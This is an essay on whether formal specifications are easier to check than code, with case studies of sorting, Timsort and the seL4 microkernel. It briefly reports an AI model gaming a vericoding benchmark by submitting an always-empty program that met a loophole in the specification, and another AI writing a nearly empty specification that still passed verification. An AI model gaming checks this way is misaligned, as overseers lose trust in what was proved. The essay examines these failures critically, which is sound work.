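# Are formal specifications shorter and easier to check than the code they govern?

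## The claim that people need only read the specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. It involves an implementation, a specification and a proof. The implementation is the code that runs. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the code must do or must never do. The proof is the argument that the implementation satisfies the specification, and a computer checks it step by step. People write specifications and proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean.

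A small function shows how the parts fit together. The integer square root of a whole number n is the largest whole number r whose square is no greater than n; for 10 it is 3. One line specifies it:

```
r × r ≤ n   and   n < (r + 1) × (r + 1)
```

This Python implementation uses Newton's method. It starts with a guess that is too large and improves the guess until it stops shrinking.

```
def isqrt(n):
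    if n == 0:
        return 0
    x = 1 << ((n.bit_length() + 1) // 2)
    while True:
        y = (x + n // x) // 2
        if y >= x:
            return x
        x = y
```

Most readers would need a while to convince themselves that the loop always stops at the right number. The specification has no loop and does not prescribe a method, so a slow program that tried 0, 1, 2 and so on until it went too far would also satisfy it. A proof that the Newton version satisfies the one-line specification establishes functional correctness, meaning that the program's results and effects are always among those the specification allows. Refinement extends this idea to any two descriptions of a system. A detailed description refines an abstract one if the abstract one allows every behaviour of the detailed one. If the specification had allowed rounding either up or down, the program above, which always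 rounds down, would still refine it.

We can apply the theorem to the running program only if everything in the trusted base is correct. This base consists of the supporting definitions, the assumptions, the proof checker, the compiler, any unverified code, and the hardware. The supporting definitions are everything the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, down to the meaning of "×". *The Prover Is the Judge* (Tobias Philipp, 2026) describes the trusted base for 77,700 lines of security software, nearly all of which AI agents wrote and proved in the language Ada/SPARK. It includes an unverified compiler, and the code for random numbers and network sockets, which the prover does not check.

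### The argument and its advocates

People conclude from theorems like these that humans need to read only the specification, not the code or the proof. This conclusion rests on three premises.

1. The proof checker is reliable. It accepts no proof of a false theorem.
2. The specification covers everything that matters about the program.
3. The specification is much easier to check than the code.

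The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that people could state the properties they want, let AI produce the code and the proof, and no longer "bother looking at the AI-generated code", much as programmers ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He says it does no harm if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The comparison with a compiler is a little generous, because source code determines nearly everything the compiled program will do, while a specification may leave most of it open.

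Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, makes a similar argument in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. He expects specification to become the core of engineering as AI takes over implementation. He grants that writing a specification is not always easy, but says it is "easier than writing the optimized implementation". As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification of a fast one. The program that counts up from 0 could serve as such a specification for the square root. Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, says the human is left with the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, together "a much smaller object" than the generated proof.

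An earlier form of the argument comes from AI safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Humans would control the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete, and AI would write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the scheme to AI systems that act in the world. A verifier produces a proof certificate, which anyone can audit, that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The reader then has much more to check, because somebody has to judge whether the world model covers all potential future effects that bear on the specification, as the paper's definition requires.

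When these proposals appeared, AI could not yet supply the proofs. In November 2025, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark 2025) reported that AI models given only a specification produced verified code in 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Less than a year later, *Vero* (2026) tested agents on whole repositories. On its linked-list task, one agent wrote code and proved that it met all 109 specifications. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters more how well people read the specifications.

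The advocates acknowledge some limits. Kleppmann says that the difficulty will move to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about, and that reading specifications still takes expertise. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means, and suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who cannot read them. Those people would then be trusting an explanation that no proof checker has examined. Tegmark and Omohundro, the most optimistic, call it quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is short in English, but a formal version also has to define the computer, what counts as getting in, and which credentials are valid.

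### How well the premises stand up

The reliability of the checker is the best-supported part of the claim, although several bugs came to light in 2026. Proof assistants such as Lean confine the final check to a kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, and Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in several languages that can catch each other's mistakes. The July 28 release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything. Lean's August 21 notes describe more bugs, some of which OpenAI found with its internal models, and one bogus proof also got past an independent kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a fault in a string-slicing function outside the kernel. Lean's developers fixed all of these. Such bugs are worrying if the proof is written by an AI that looks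 for them. But each fix works for every project and doesn't add to what people have to read in any particular specification.

The claim is weaker on coverage, because a specification can omit behavior that only the code records. One of Philipp's agents built an implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys. The prover accepted everything because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening handshake also succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Reading the specification would not have revealed the mistake, but comparing the code with the SSH standard might have.

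Specifying more can close such a gap, but it makes the specification longer. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that this happens with the lower layers of a system. If the theorem must cover the compiler and the chip as well as the code, its statement becomes vastly longer than the short, readable description people hope for, and reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the code.

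Writers offer little argument for the premise that specifications are easier to check than code. Kleppmann compares writing a specification with writing a proof by hand, de Moura compares it with writing optimised code, and Miranda compares checking a statement with checking a proof. All three may be right, but their comparisons leave open whether reading the specification is easier than reading the code, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

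Eitan Farchi's *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. Farchi had an AI model generate a 106-line Python simulation of bank transfers, and proved that the transfers it was meant to carry out never change the total amount of money. When he added scheduled transfers, the code grew to 265 lines and the property stayed the same. This is limited evidence, because a program that never moves any money also keeps the total constant. The fuller description of accounts, owners and planned transfers did have to grow. The AI-generated version of that description also initially let a transfer debit an account that the stated user did not own. Farchi caught this error by reading, since the proof about totals holds whoever owns the accounts. He makes clear that he did not verify the code itself.

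The evidence from real projects in the following sections is mainly about whether specifications are easier to check than code. It also concerns coverage in cases where closing a gap makes the specification longer.

### Counting lines

The obvious measure is the specification-to-code ratio, which is lines of specification divided by lines of implementation. For the square root, it is 1 to 9. It would be 1 to 7 if the programmer had put each "return" on the same line as its condition, so the ratio depends partly on the programmer's formatting style.

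A line of logic can state several conditions that would take a page of C, so the ratio of their lengths is a rough guide at best. Line counts also leave out library text on both sides. The Python code calls a built-in function for the length of a number in binary, and the specification uses multiplication without defining it. When code is generated, it is unclear which lines to count. If a tool expands a short table into thousands of lines of code, a reader may prefer to check the table, but then the tool becomes part of the trusted base.

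Philipp's count of 77,700 lines leaves out comments and blank lines, as is common practice. It still doesn't give a ratio of specification to code, because Ada/SPARK programmers write contracts and hints for the prover in the same language as the code, and his total includes all of it. In Chechik, Kang and colleagues' *Specification Engineering*, the report of a seminar held in September 2025, Pamela Zave says that 62% of her formal model of network architecture exists purely to validate the model. Whether that 62% counts as specification depends on the definition, and the seminar's participants could not agree on one. Some of them accepted nearly any software artefact as a specification, including code. A ratio therefore means little unless the source says what was counted and in which notation.

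The most common error is to count proof as specification. *AI for Program Verification*, an abstract by Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025), calls specifications "often enormous in size". Its example is seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system), whose first version it says required 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Almost all of those lines are proof, and the abstract's own introduction calls them "proof script". Kleppmann correctly counts them as proof, dividing the 200,000 lines by the kernel's 8,700 lines of C to get 23 lines of proof per line of code. The specification is about 4,900 lines, so counting the proof makes it look about forty times as long. The abstract also says the CompCert compiler's specification is eight times the size of its code, which again makes sense only if the count includes proof.

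Careful people make this mistake because a large proof contains thousands of intermediate statements about individual functions, and each of them looks like a specification. Cadar and Roychoudhury have these in mind when they write about specifications for individual units of code. A person or an AI does have to write these statements, but they serve only as steps towards the final theorem, and if one of them is wrong the proof fails. Ilya Sergey's 2018 lecture slides, under the heading "Proofs don't have to be trusted!", separate the assumptions and the theorem's statement from the proof script.

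Any collection of verified projects is a skewed sample. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that systems with a natural specification, such as compilers and microkernels, are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. If so, the ratios of specification length to code length in the famous projects will make the claim look stronger than it is for most software.

### Short texts that are hard to check

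A low ratio does not settle the matter, because a short text can still be hard to check. One reason is dense notation. The line

```
not (r × r > n or (r + 1) × (r + 1) ≤ n)
```

means exactly what the first specification of the square root means, and most people will find it slower going. Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz measured the effect, in an experiment that Maoz presented at the seminar. They gave 181 participants tasks based on 59 Boolean formulas (conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not") and recorded speed and correctness. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. Temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, has a reputation for being harder still to read and write correctly.

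Unfamiliar concepts are a separate difficulty, because a specification may depend on a definition it doesn't include. Suppose "×" in the square-root specification means multiplication on a 32-bit machine, where results wrap around to 0 after 4,294,967,295. Then the same text accepts 65,536 as the square root of 0, because the square of 65,536 wraps around to 0 and the square of 65,537 wraps around to 131,073, which is greater than 0.

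Omissions are worse because nothing on the page shows them. If the second half of the specification were deleted, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy what remains. Proof gives little protection against omissions, because a specification that requires too little is easier to prove, whereas one that requires too much makes the proof fail and somebody will investigate. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in a set of short Lean specifications that researchers use to test AI. The AI model Claude wrote its own version of each specification and tried to prove the two equivalent. Where they differed, it judged the reference specification wrong in 66 cases and its own wrong in 9. The references tended to be too permissive.

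Trying to write a wrong program that still passes verification can expose some omissions in a specification. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark built from real software issues, an auditor tries to write such a program, one that a reader of the issue would call wrong. It succeeded twice in 2,997 checks, which suggests that careful authors can make such gaps rare. Human review is less dependable, but it catches errors that proof cannot. *AuXSpec* (2026) had people review 300 reference problems and compared their findings with the errors found during proof attempts. Of the 14 errors, the reviewers alone found 9, all of them cases where a theorem had already been proved against the wrong statement. Both methods found 3, and only proof attempts exposed the other 2, which had passed human review.

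## Sorting a list: one specification for many programs

Sorting is a good first case because everybody knows what the result should look like, and programmers have invented many ways to produce it. Gernot Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) builds up the specification one condition at a time. Heiser, who helped develop seL4, wanted to show that the length of a proof means little unless we know how much it proves.

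He lists five conditions for a function that sorts integers: its output must be a list of integers, be as long as the input, be in ascending order, contain only numbers from the input, and contain each number as often as the input does. If we leave out the last condition, a wrong program can satisfy the other four.

| Conditions so far | Wrong program that satisfies them | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
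| A list comes back | Always returns the empty list | [3, 1, 2] | [] |
| ... as long as the input | Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] |
| ... in ascending order | Counts up from 0 | [3, 1, 2] | [0, 1, 2] |
| ... containing only numbers from the input | Sorts correctly, then overwrites the second number with the first | [1, 0, 1] | [0, 0, 1] |

Heiser declines to write out the condition that each number must occur equally often in the input and output, "as I'm sure I'd stuff it up". He claims that the other four conditions would be enough if all the numbers in the input were different, but this is false. The program in the last row turns [2, 1] into [1, 1], which has the right length, is in ascending order (his formula allows equal neighbours) and contains only numbers from the input.

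Requiring each number to occur equally often in both lists already guarantees that the lengths match and that the output contains only numbers from the input, so those conditions become redundant. The finished specification requires only that the output is sorted and that it is a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers in some order.

### Fourteen lines of specification, ten lines of code

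Here is the specification for sorting a list of natural numbers, in Rocq's notation. In it, `[]` is the empty list, `x :: rest` is a list that starts with x, `In y rest` means that y occurs in the rest, and `/\` means "and".

```
Fixpoint sorted (l : list nat) : Prop :=
  match l with
  | [] => True
  | x :: rest => (forall y, In y rest -> x <= y) /\ sorted rest
  end.
```

Fixpoint count (x : nat) (l : list nat) : nat :=
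  match l with
  | [] => 0
  | y :: rest => if x =? y then 1 + count x rest else count x rest
  end.

Definition permutation (a b : list nat) : Prop :=
  forall x, count x a = count x b.

Definition correct_sort (sort : list nat -> list nat) : Prop :=
  forall a, sorted (sort a) /\ permutation a (sort a).
```

A list is sorted if its first number is no greater than any later one and the rest is sorted too. Two lists are permutations of each other if every number appears the same number of times in both. Rocq accepts only functions that terminate and return a value of the declared type, so the specification doesn't need a separate line requiring the function to return a list.

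Insertion sort takes each number in turn and puts it in its place in a list that is already sorted:

```
Fixpoint insert (x : nat) (l : list nat) : list nat :=
  match l with
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: rest => if x <=? y then x :: l else y :: insert x rest
  end.
```

Fixpoint insertion_sort (l : list nat) : list nat :=
  match l with
  | [] => []
  | x :: rest => insert x (insertion_sort rest)
  end.
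```

Without blank lines, the specification has 14 lines and the program 10. Reading the specification instead of the program doesn't help someone who wants to know whether this program sorts, and the program may well be easier to read. If we take "sorted" and "permutation" from a library, we can count only the last two lines of the specification, but the theorem still depends on those definitions. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* defines "sorted" itself and takes "permutation" from a library. It also gives alternative definitions of "sorted" and asks students to prove them equivalent, which is a good way to catch a mistake in any of them.

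The 14 lines don't mention insertion, so they can also specify any other sorting method. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* uses the same two conditions for a version that rearranges an array in place. That version is harder to verify because the array temporarily stops being a permutation of the input while the program shifts numbers along. In *WybeCoder* (2026), AI generated a heapsort, which works quite differently from insertion sort, and proved it correct. The heapsort's specification has three lines, and the one about the size of the result follows from the permutation condition.

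### Timsort

The specification saves much more reading when the program is a production sort. Tim Peters designed Timsort for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it for sorting objects. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues count 505 lines in the Java version, excluding comments, in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017). That is about 36 times as long as our 14-line specification, although sorting objects needs a slightly different one. Java's separate sort for numbers is longer still. Its class has more than 3,000 lines and combines four algorithms, according to the KeY Project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017).

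The specification is shorter than Timsort's code because the requirement is simple and doesn't include speed. Timsort's extra lines are there to make it fast.

They also made a defect harder to notice. Timsort divides its input into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them into longer ones. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged. Each length is supposed to exceed the next one, and also the sum of the next two. If this rule holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the end of the list to the front that few runs can be waiting at once, so the Java programmers reserved 40 places for the largest arrays.

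In 2015, de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify the Java code with KeY, a proof tool for Java, and found that it could break the rule. Suppose the waiting runs have these lengths, and the program has just added the 30:

```
120, 80, 25, 20, 30
```

Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, and also less than 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20:

```
120, 80, 45, 30
```

It then checks only the last three lengths and stops merging, because 80 exceeds 45 + 30 and 45 exceeds 30. But 120 does not exceed 80 + 45. With enough violations like this one, the list of waiting runs outgrows its reserved space. The researchers built an array of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places in that space, and Java's sort crashed on it. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find such an input.

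The short specification did not have to change. It requires a sorted list for every input, and a program that crashes returns no list, so the old code had always violated it. The rule about run lengths is part of one sorting method, and users don't need to know about it.

De Gouw and colleagues recommended checking a fourth run length, and proved with KeY that this cures the crash. Python adopted the extra check, but Java's developers kept the faulty method and reserved more space instead. In OpenJDK's review thread, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824*, a reviewer asked where the new number, 49, had come from and how anyone knew it was big enough. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that it was too small, by constructing an input that needed 50 places. They traced the mistake to the claim that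 two neighbouring runs can never both break the rule, which de Gouw and colleagues had proved only by hand. Java finally added the missing check in a change that Sandoz (2018) reviewed in *RFR*.

The KeY proof does not show that Timsort sorts, however. After finding the defect, de Gouw and colleagues gave up on proving that the output is sorted and a permutation of the input. Their top-level contract assumes that the array exists and that the bounds of the part to be sorted make sense. It guarantees only that the method finishes without an exception, and the clause for any further guarantee is just "true". A method that returned immediately and left the array untouched would satisfy it. The proof needed another 508 lines of contracts and conditions inside the program, about as many as there are lines of code, but these help prove only that the method finishes without an exception. Auger and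 colleagues call the repaired algorithm "formally certified", but this does not mean that a computer had checked that it sorts.

Fast industrial code can still be fully verified. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* describes a proof for a Java program that its programmers had optimised by hand for modern processors. The contract requires the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input. The work exposed a bug, also latent in the original C++ version, and showed that one part of the code could be simplified.

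### What happens when we ask for more

For numbers, only one list satisfies the specification, because equal numbers are indistinguishable. This depends on "≤" being a total order, so that any two different values have a definite order. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a language whose compiler has an AI model write the implementation, the model must prove this before the verifier accepts that sorting has a single result. If people are sorted by age, Ann and Bob may both be 42, and either may come first. A stable sort keeps such people in their original order, which matters if someone has already sorted them by name. We can specify stability like this:

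```
Definition stable (sort : list person -> list person) : Prop :=
  forall a k, filter (fun p => age p =? k) (sort a)
            = filter (fun p => age p =? k) a.
```

Stability means that for every age k, the people of that age form the same list before and after sorting. We also need one line to define a person and two to define when two people are the same, so the specification grows from 14 lines to 20. Stability already implies the permutation condition, since a sort that loses or duplicates somebody changes the list for that person's age. An experienced author would therefore delete the redundant lines, leaving 11. The shorter specification requires the same things, but readers have to work out that nobody can go missing.

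Java also lets callers supply their own comparison, and a faulty one may put A before B, B before C and C before A. Timsort sometimes detects this and throws an exception, but De Gouw and colleagues removed that check from the code they verified. A complete specification would have to define what makes a comparison consistent, and either require callers to supply a consistent one or state what happens when they don't.

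A time limit is harder to add. Given a million numbers in descending order, insertion sort compares every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good algorithm needs roughly 20 million. Both return the same lists, and our specification describes only the lists, so no condition on them can distinguish the two algorithms. The specification needs a cost model, which defines which steps count and how much weight each one gets. We could have the program return its number of comparisons along with the sorted list, but then somebody would have to read the code to check that the count is correct. Alternatively, the semantics of the programming language could assign a weight to every operation. The program wouldn't have to change, but the supporting definition would be much larger.

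Peters announced in 2002 that Timsort's running time grows no faster than n log n, where n is the length of the input, but the first proof, done on paper by Auger and colleagues, was published more than ten years later. Their proof counts only comparisons and counts each merge as the combined length of its two runs. They also prove a tighter limit, n + n log ρ, where ρ is the number of runs in the input, which explains why Timsort is so quick on data that is nearly in order. A specification of this limit would also have to define a run, a concept that so far only the implementation has needed.

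### The conditions people forget

Novices seldom forget that a sorted list must be in order, but they more often forget conditions that seem too obvious to mention, such as that it must contain the same items as the original. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2020) describes an assignment in which students, most of them in their first semester, wrote a program to check whether another program had sorted people by age. Of 202 serious attempts, 4 accepted lists in the wrong order, 16 accepted lists of the wrong length, and 34 accepted lists with the wrong people in them. Three quarters of the attempts passed all the tests.

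The true figure may be lower, because the tests also have a gap. The researchers count two lists as having the "same elements" if the same people occur in both, however often. By that definition, [0, 0, 1] has the same elements as [1, 0, 1]. It also has the same length and is in order, so a student's check could wrongly accept it as a sorted version of [1, 0, 1] and still pass every test they describe. A follow-up, *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (2021), reports a similar mistake in the researchers' own definition of topological sorting, which orders tasks so that each comes after those it depends on. They noticed the mistake only when they compared the tests produced from that definition with a suite that course staff had refined over several years.

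Written network standards have similar gaps. According to *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), readers notice a missing case only when they think of a situation that exposes it.

AI models leave conditions out too. In one task from *VeriContest* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. The specification it wrote required only that the result have two entries. Its program passed every test and the verifier accepted the proof, so neither check revealed that the specification was almost empty. Programmers may not notice such gaps either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gave programmers descriptions of functions and machine-generated conditions to judge, and found that they judged the conditions poorly and were too confident in their answers.

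Sometimes the condition is there but in the wrong place. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It requires the result to be sorted and adds, in effect:

```
x is in the result   if and only if   x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result
```

This condition looks right, and the correct answer satisfies it, but so does the empty list. If the input is [5, 3, 5] and the result is empty, then "5 is in the result" and "5 occurs exactly once in the result" are both false, so the condition holds for 5, and likewise for every other number. An AI model found this loophole and submitted a program that always returns the empty list, with a valid proof. Checking the worked example in the file would not have revealed the fault, because the example shows a correct answer and somebody has to try a wrong one to find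 the fault.

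## The seL4 microkernel: 4,900 lines of specification for 8,700 lines of C

The kernel of an operating system runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the jobs that need this privilege, such as dividing memory among programs and passing messages between them, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs, including the drivers for disks and network cards. A kernel's specification must still cover many different requests, most of which can fail in several ways, whereas a sorting function's specification describes only one result.

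*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Programs on seL4 run as threads, which take turns on the processor. A thread can use a page of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token of permission that the kernel keeps for it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports six system calls, which are the ways a program can call the kernel. But what a call does depends on the kind of object its capability refers to, so the interface is much larger than six calls suggest.

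The proof connects the kernel's abstract specification, its executable specification and its C code. The abstract specification, which the team wrote by hand in Isabelle, describes what the kernel does in response to each request. The executable specification describes how the kernel does it, using particular data structures and algorithms. Developers wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The developers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast. One proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and another shows that the C code refines the executable one. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. The executable specification does not appear in that final theorem, so readers can skip it, as they can skip the proof.

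### One scheduler at three levels

The scheduler decides which thread runs next. This is its abstract specification in the 2009 paper, with comments added:

```
schedule ≡ do
  threads ← all_active_tcbs;     (* the set of all runnable threads *)
  thread ← select threads;       (* any one of them *)
  switch_to_thread thread
od OR switch_to_idle_thread      (* or the thread that runs when none is ready *)
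```

This definition includes no priorities or turn-taking. It doesn't require that a ready thread ever run, so a kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy it.

The executable specification fixes a policy. It keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues from the highest priority down. Translated from Haskell into Python, the search looks like this:

```
def choose_thread():
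    for priority in highest_to_lowest:
        for thread in list(queue[priority]):
            if runnable(thread):
                switch_to(thread)
                return
            remove_from_queue(thread)
    switch_to_idle_thread()
```

Only the data layout is still undecided at this level. A capability must fit into 64 bits, for example, but the C programmer decides which bits hold what.

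For the C level, the paper prints a different part of the scheduler, the function that changes a thread's priority. Its central lines move the thread from one queue to another:

```
oldprio = tptr->tcbPriority;
ksReadyQueues[oldprio] =                      /* leave the old queue */
    tcbSchedDequeue(tptr, ksReadyQueues[oldprio]);
if (isRunnable(tptr)) {                       /* join the new one */
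    ksReadyQueues[prio] =
        tcbSchedEnqueue(tptr, ksReadyQueues[prio]);
}
```

A C programmer can follow these lines easily. They are correct only if `tptr` points to a real thread and the links of both queues are intact, which depends on code elsewhere in the kernel. C leaves the choice of machine instructions to the compiler.

The specification for sorting numbers is short because the one result it allows is easy to describe, while the scheduler's is short because it leaves open which thread runs next. To find out whether an urgent thread will run before a less urgent one, somebody would have to read the Haskell or the C.

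### Two ratios

Klein and colleagues give these sizes for the whole kernel:

| Description | Lines as people wrote it | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 (Isabelle) | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 |

At 4,900 lines, the specification is 56% as long as the 8,700 lines of C, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing which of the two to read. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group that built seL4, puts the 200,000 lines of proof at roughly 3,500 printed pages. At that rate, the specification would fill about 86 pages and the C code about 152.

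The 2009 paper calls the specification one third the size of the code because 4,900 divided by 15,000 is 33%. This ratio measures how much less the specification describes than the code when both are in the same notation, not their lengths as written. Even so, it probably makes the specification look slightly smaller than it should. People wrote the 4,900 lines, but a program generated the 15,000, and generated text tends to be longer. Translation into Isabelle more than doubled the length of the Haskell prototype without making the kernel do anything more.

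At 4,900 lines, the specification is 86% as long as the Haskell prototype, which completely describes the kernel's design and can run programs on a simulator. Much of the saving over C therefore seems to come from using a more concise language, and less from leaving out how the kernel works.

The 8,700 lines of C include 1,200 lines of boot code, which the theorem does not cover. If we count only the 7,500 lines that the team verified, the ratio of specification to code rises to 65%.

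Writing the specification took about 4 person-months, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel, including both the Haskell prototype and the C code. That supports de Moura's claim that specifications are easier to write than optimised implementations, although the 4 person-months don't include the corrections that followed.

### Why the specification is not shorter

A program requests a service from the kernel by putting numbers into the processor's registers. If the kernel decoded those numbers differently from how the program's author intended, the program would fail. The abstract specification therefore defines how programs encode their requests and which error the kernel returns for an invalid one. Any kernel that refines this specification is binary compatible with seL4, so existing programs can run on it without changes.

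The specification mostly uses machine words of a fixed size, such as 32 bits, and rarely uses whole numbers of unlimited size, so readers have to allow for results that wrap around. It also models memory and pointers explicitly.

The abstract specification gives less detail about the kernel's own records, which programs cannot see. The kernel must record which capabilities derive from which others, so that it can withdraw all of them before it reuses a piece of memory. This record is a tree in the abstract specification, but in the executable specification it is a doubly linked list that stores each entry's level, and the kernel has to update the links one by one.

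Leaving out the formats would have made the specification shorter but the theorem weaker. The theorem covers requests exactly as programs make them, so it guarantees that the kernel checks their arguments correctly and that no malformed or malicious request can subvert it. If the specification had started with decoded requests, somebody would have had to review the decoding in C, where a missing check can let an attacker in.

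### What changed during the proof

The first stage of the proof compared the abstract specification with the executable one. During this stage, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification, about one for every 16 lines, and 200 to the executable one. About half of these 500 changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The bugs included missing checks on user input and operations whose side effects broke rules the rest of the kernel relied on.

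The second stage, which compared the executable specification with the C code, led to another 78 changes to the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier. The other 34 added implementation limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers. The specifications had allowed more than the C code could handle, so the proof could not succeed until someone removed the limit from the code or stated it in the specification.

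The 300 changes are good evidence that experts make mistakes when writing a specification of this size, and that a second, independent description exposes many of them. They provide less evidence about mistakes that both descriptions shared, or about behavior that the abstract specification allowed by accident, because neither makes a proof fail.

### The cynic's objection

Klein and colleagues accept that the proof does not guarantee the behaviour users expect, and that a cynic could say it shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argue that the specification is more abstract, and therefore easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs are gone.

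The second part of the reply is convincing. If its assumptions hold, the proof establishes that the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in an endless loop, so nobody has to look for such faults in the specification or the code. People also tend to overlook these faults. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the second stage of the proof, and the proof found another 144. Many had trivial causes but could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the code checked for the value 0 to see whether no interrupt was waiting, although the hardware reports 255 in that case.

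seL4's developers report that since 2009 nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, which now comes to about 10,000 lines. A cynic could answer that this is true almost by definition, since behaviour that matches the specification does not count as a defect, even if it surprises everyone. But the same developers did find small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, so the record is not just a matter of definition.

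There is also some evidence that the specification is easier to reason about than the code. In 2014 Klein and colleagues reported that it took 7.4 person-months to prove, from the abstract specification, that programs cannot change data without permission. They estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long. Their estimate is about the effort of proving, and doesn't show that the specification is easier to read.

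Their next proof, that secrets do not leak from one group of programs to another, is better evidence for the cynic. It uncovered many ways for information to pass between groups, and some of them surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years and knew its specification as well as anybody.

One problem was that the original scheduler let one group's activity influence when another group ran, and a program can learn something from when it runs. The abstract specification allowed this because it allowed any choice of thread. That freedom doesn't compromise functional correctness, but it can leak secrets. For example, if a specification lets the kernel set a variable to either 0 or 1, an implementation could reveal another program's secret bit by always setting the variable to the opposite value, and it would still refine the specification.

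The team changed the scheduler so that groups take turns in a fixed order, and wrote a deterministic version of the abstract specification that leaves no choices visible to programs. Writing this version and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the original specification. They dealt with most of the other leaks by restricting the system's configuration.

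Somebody has to check the specification, and the seL4 developers don't rely on reading alone. They run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some of these tests run verified code to confirm that the interface behaves as the developers intended, which in effect checks the specification.

### What else the theorem depends on

The specification relies on supporting definitions elsewhere in seL4's repository. A library defines the notation for programs that make arbitrary choices, other files describe the interface to the machine, and another definition covers how the kernel and user programs take turns. In the original version, a user program could do anything to the memory it had access to, so the theorem holds for malicious programs too.

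The 2009 theorem also depended on a definition of the C language and on the compiler. The team later used automatic tools to prove that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code should. Heiser (2026), in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety*, lists this proof for 32-bit ARM and RISC-V processors. On those processors, users have to trust a formal model of the processor's instructions instead of the compiler and the definition of C.

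Such a dependency crashed the verified kernel when the team first compiled it with CompCert, a verified compiler. Neither proof was wrong, but the scripts that assemble the compiled pieces into one program had relied on behavior of the previous compiler that the C standard does not guarantee.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs still take for granted:

- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its initial state, and the proof begins after they have run.
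- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM, and a similar number on other processors, handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- **Caches.** The proof assumes that the kernel manages correctly both the processor's fast copies of memory and its stored address translations.
- **Devices.** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. Either the system has none, or their drivers must keep them from overwriting the kernel.
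- **The kernel's own use of memory.** The team proved conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, but the proof assistant cannot tell whether they thought of every condition.

The hardware must also work as modeled. The proofs apply only to single-core configurations (Heiser 2026).

A reader who relies on the proof must still check the code it doesn't cover. In 2009 that was 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 lines of assembly, which brought the total to 6,700 lines with the 4,900-line specification. The whole kernel, including assembly, was 9,300 lines, so the proof reduced the reading to 72% of that, not counting the supporting definitions outside the specification. It did replace much of the hardest material, since the remaining C code runs only at startup.

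### How the specification has grown

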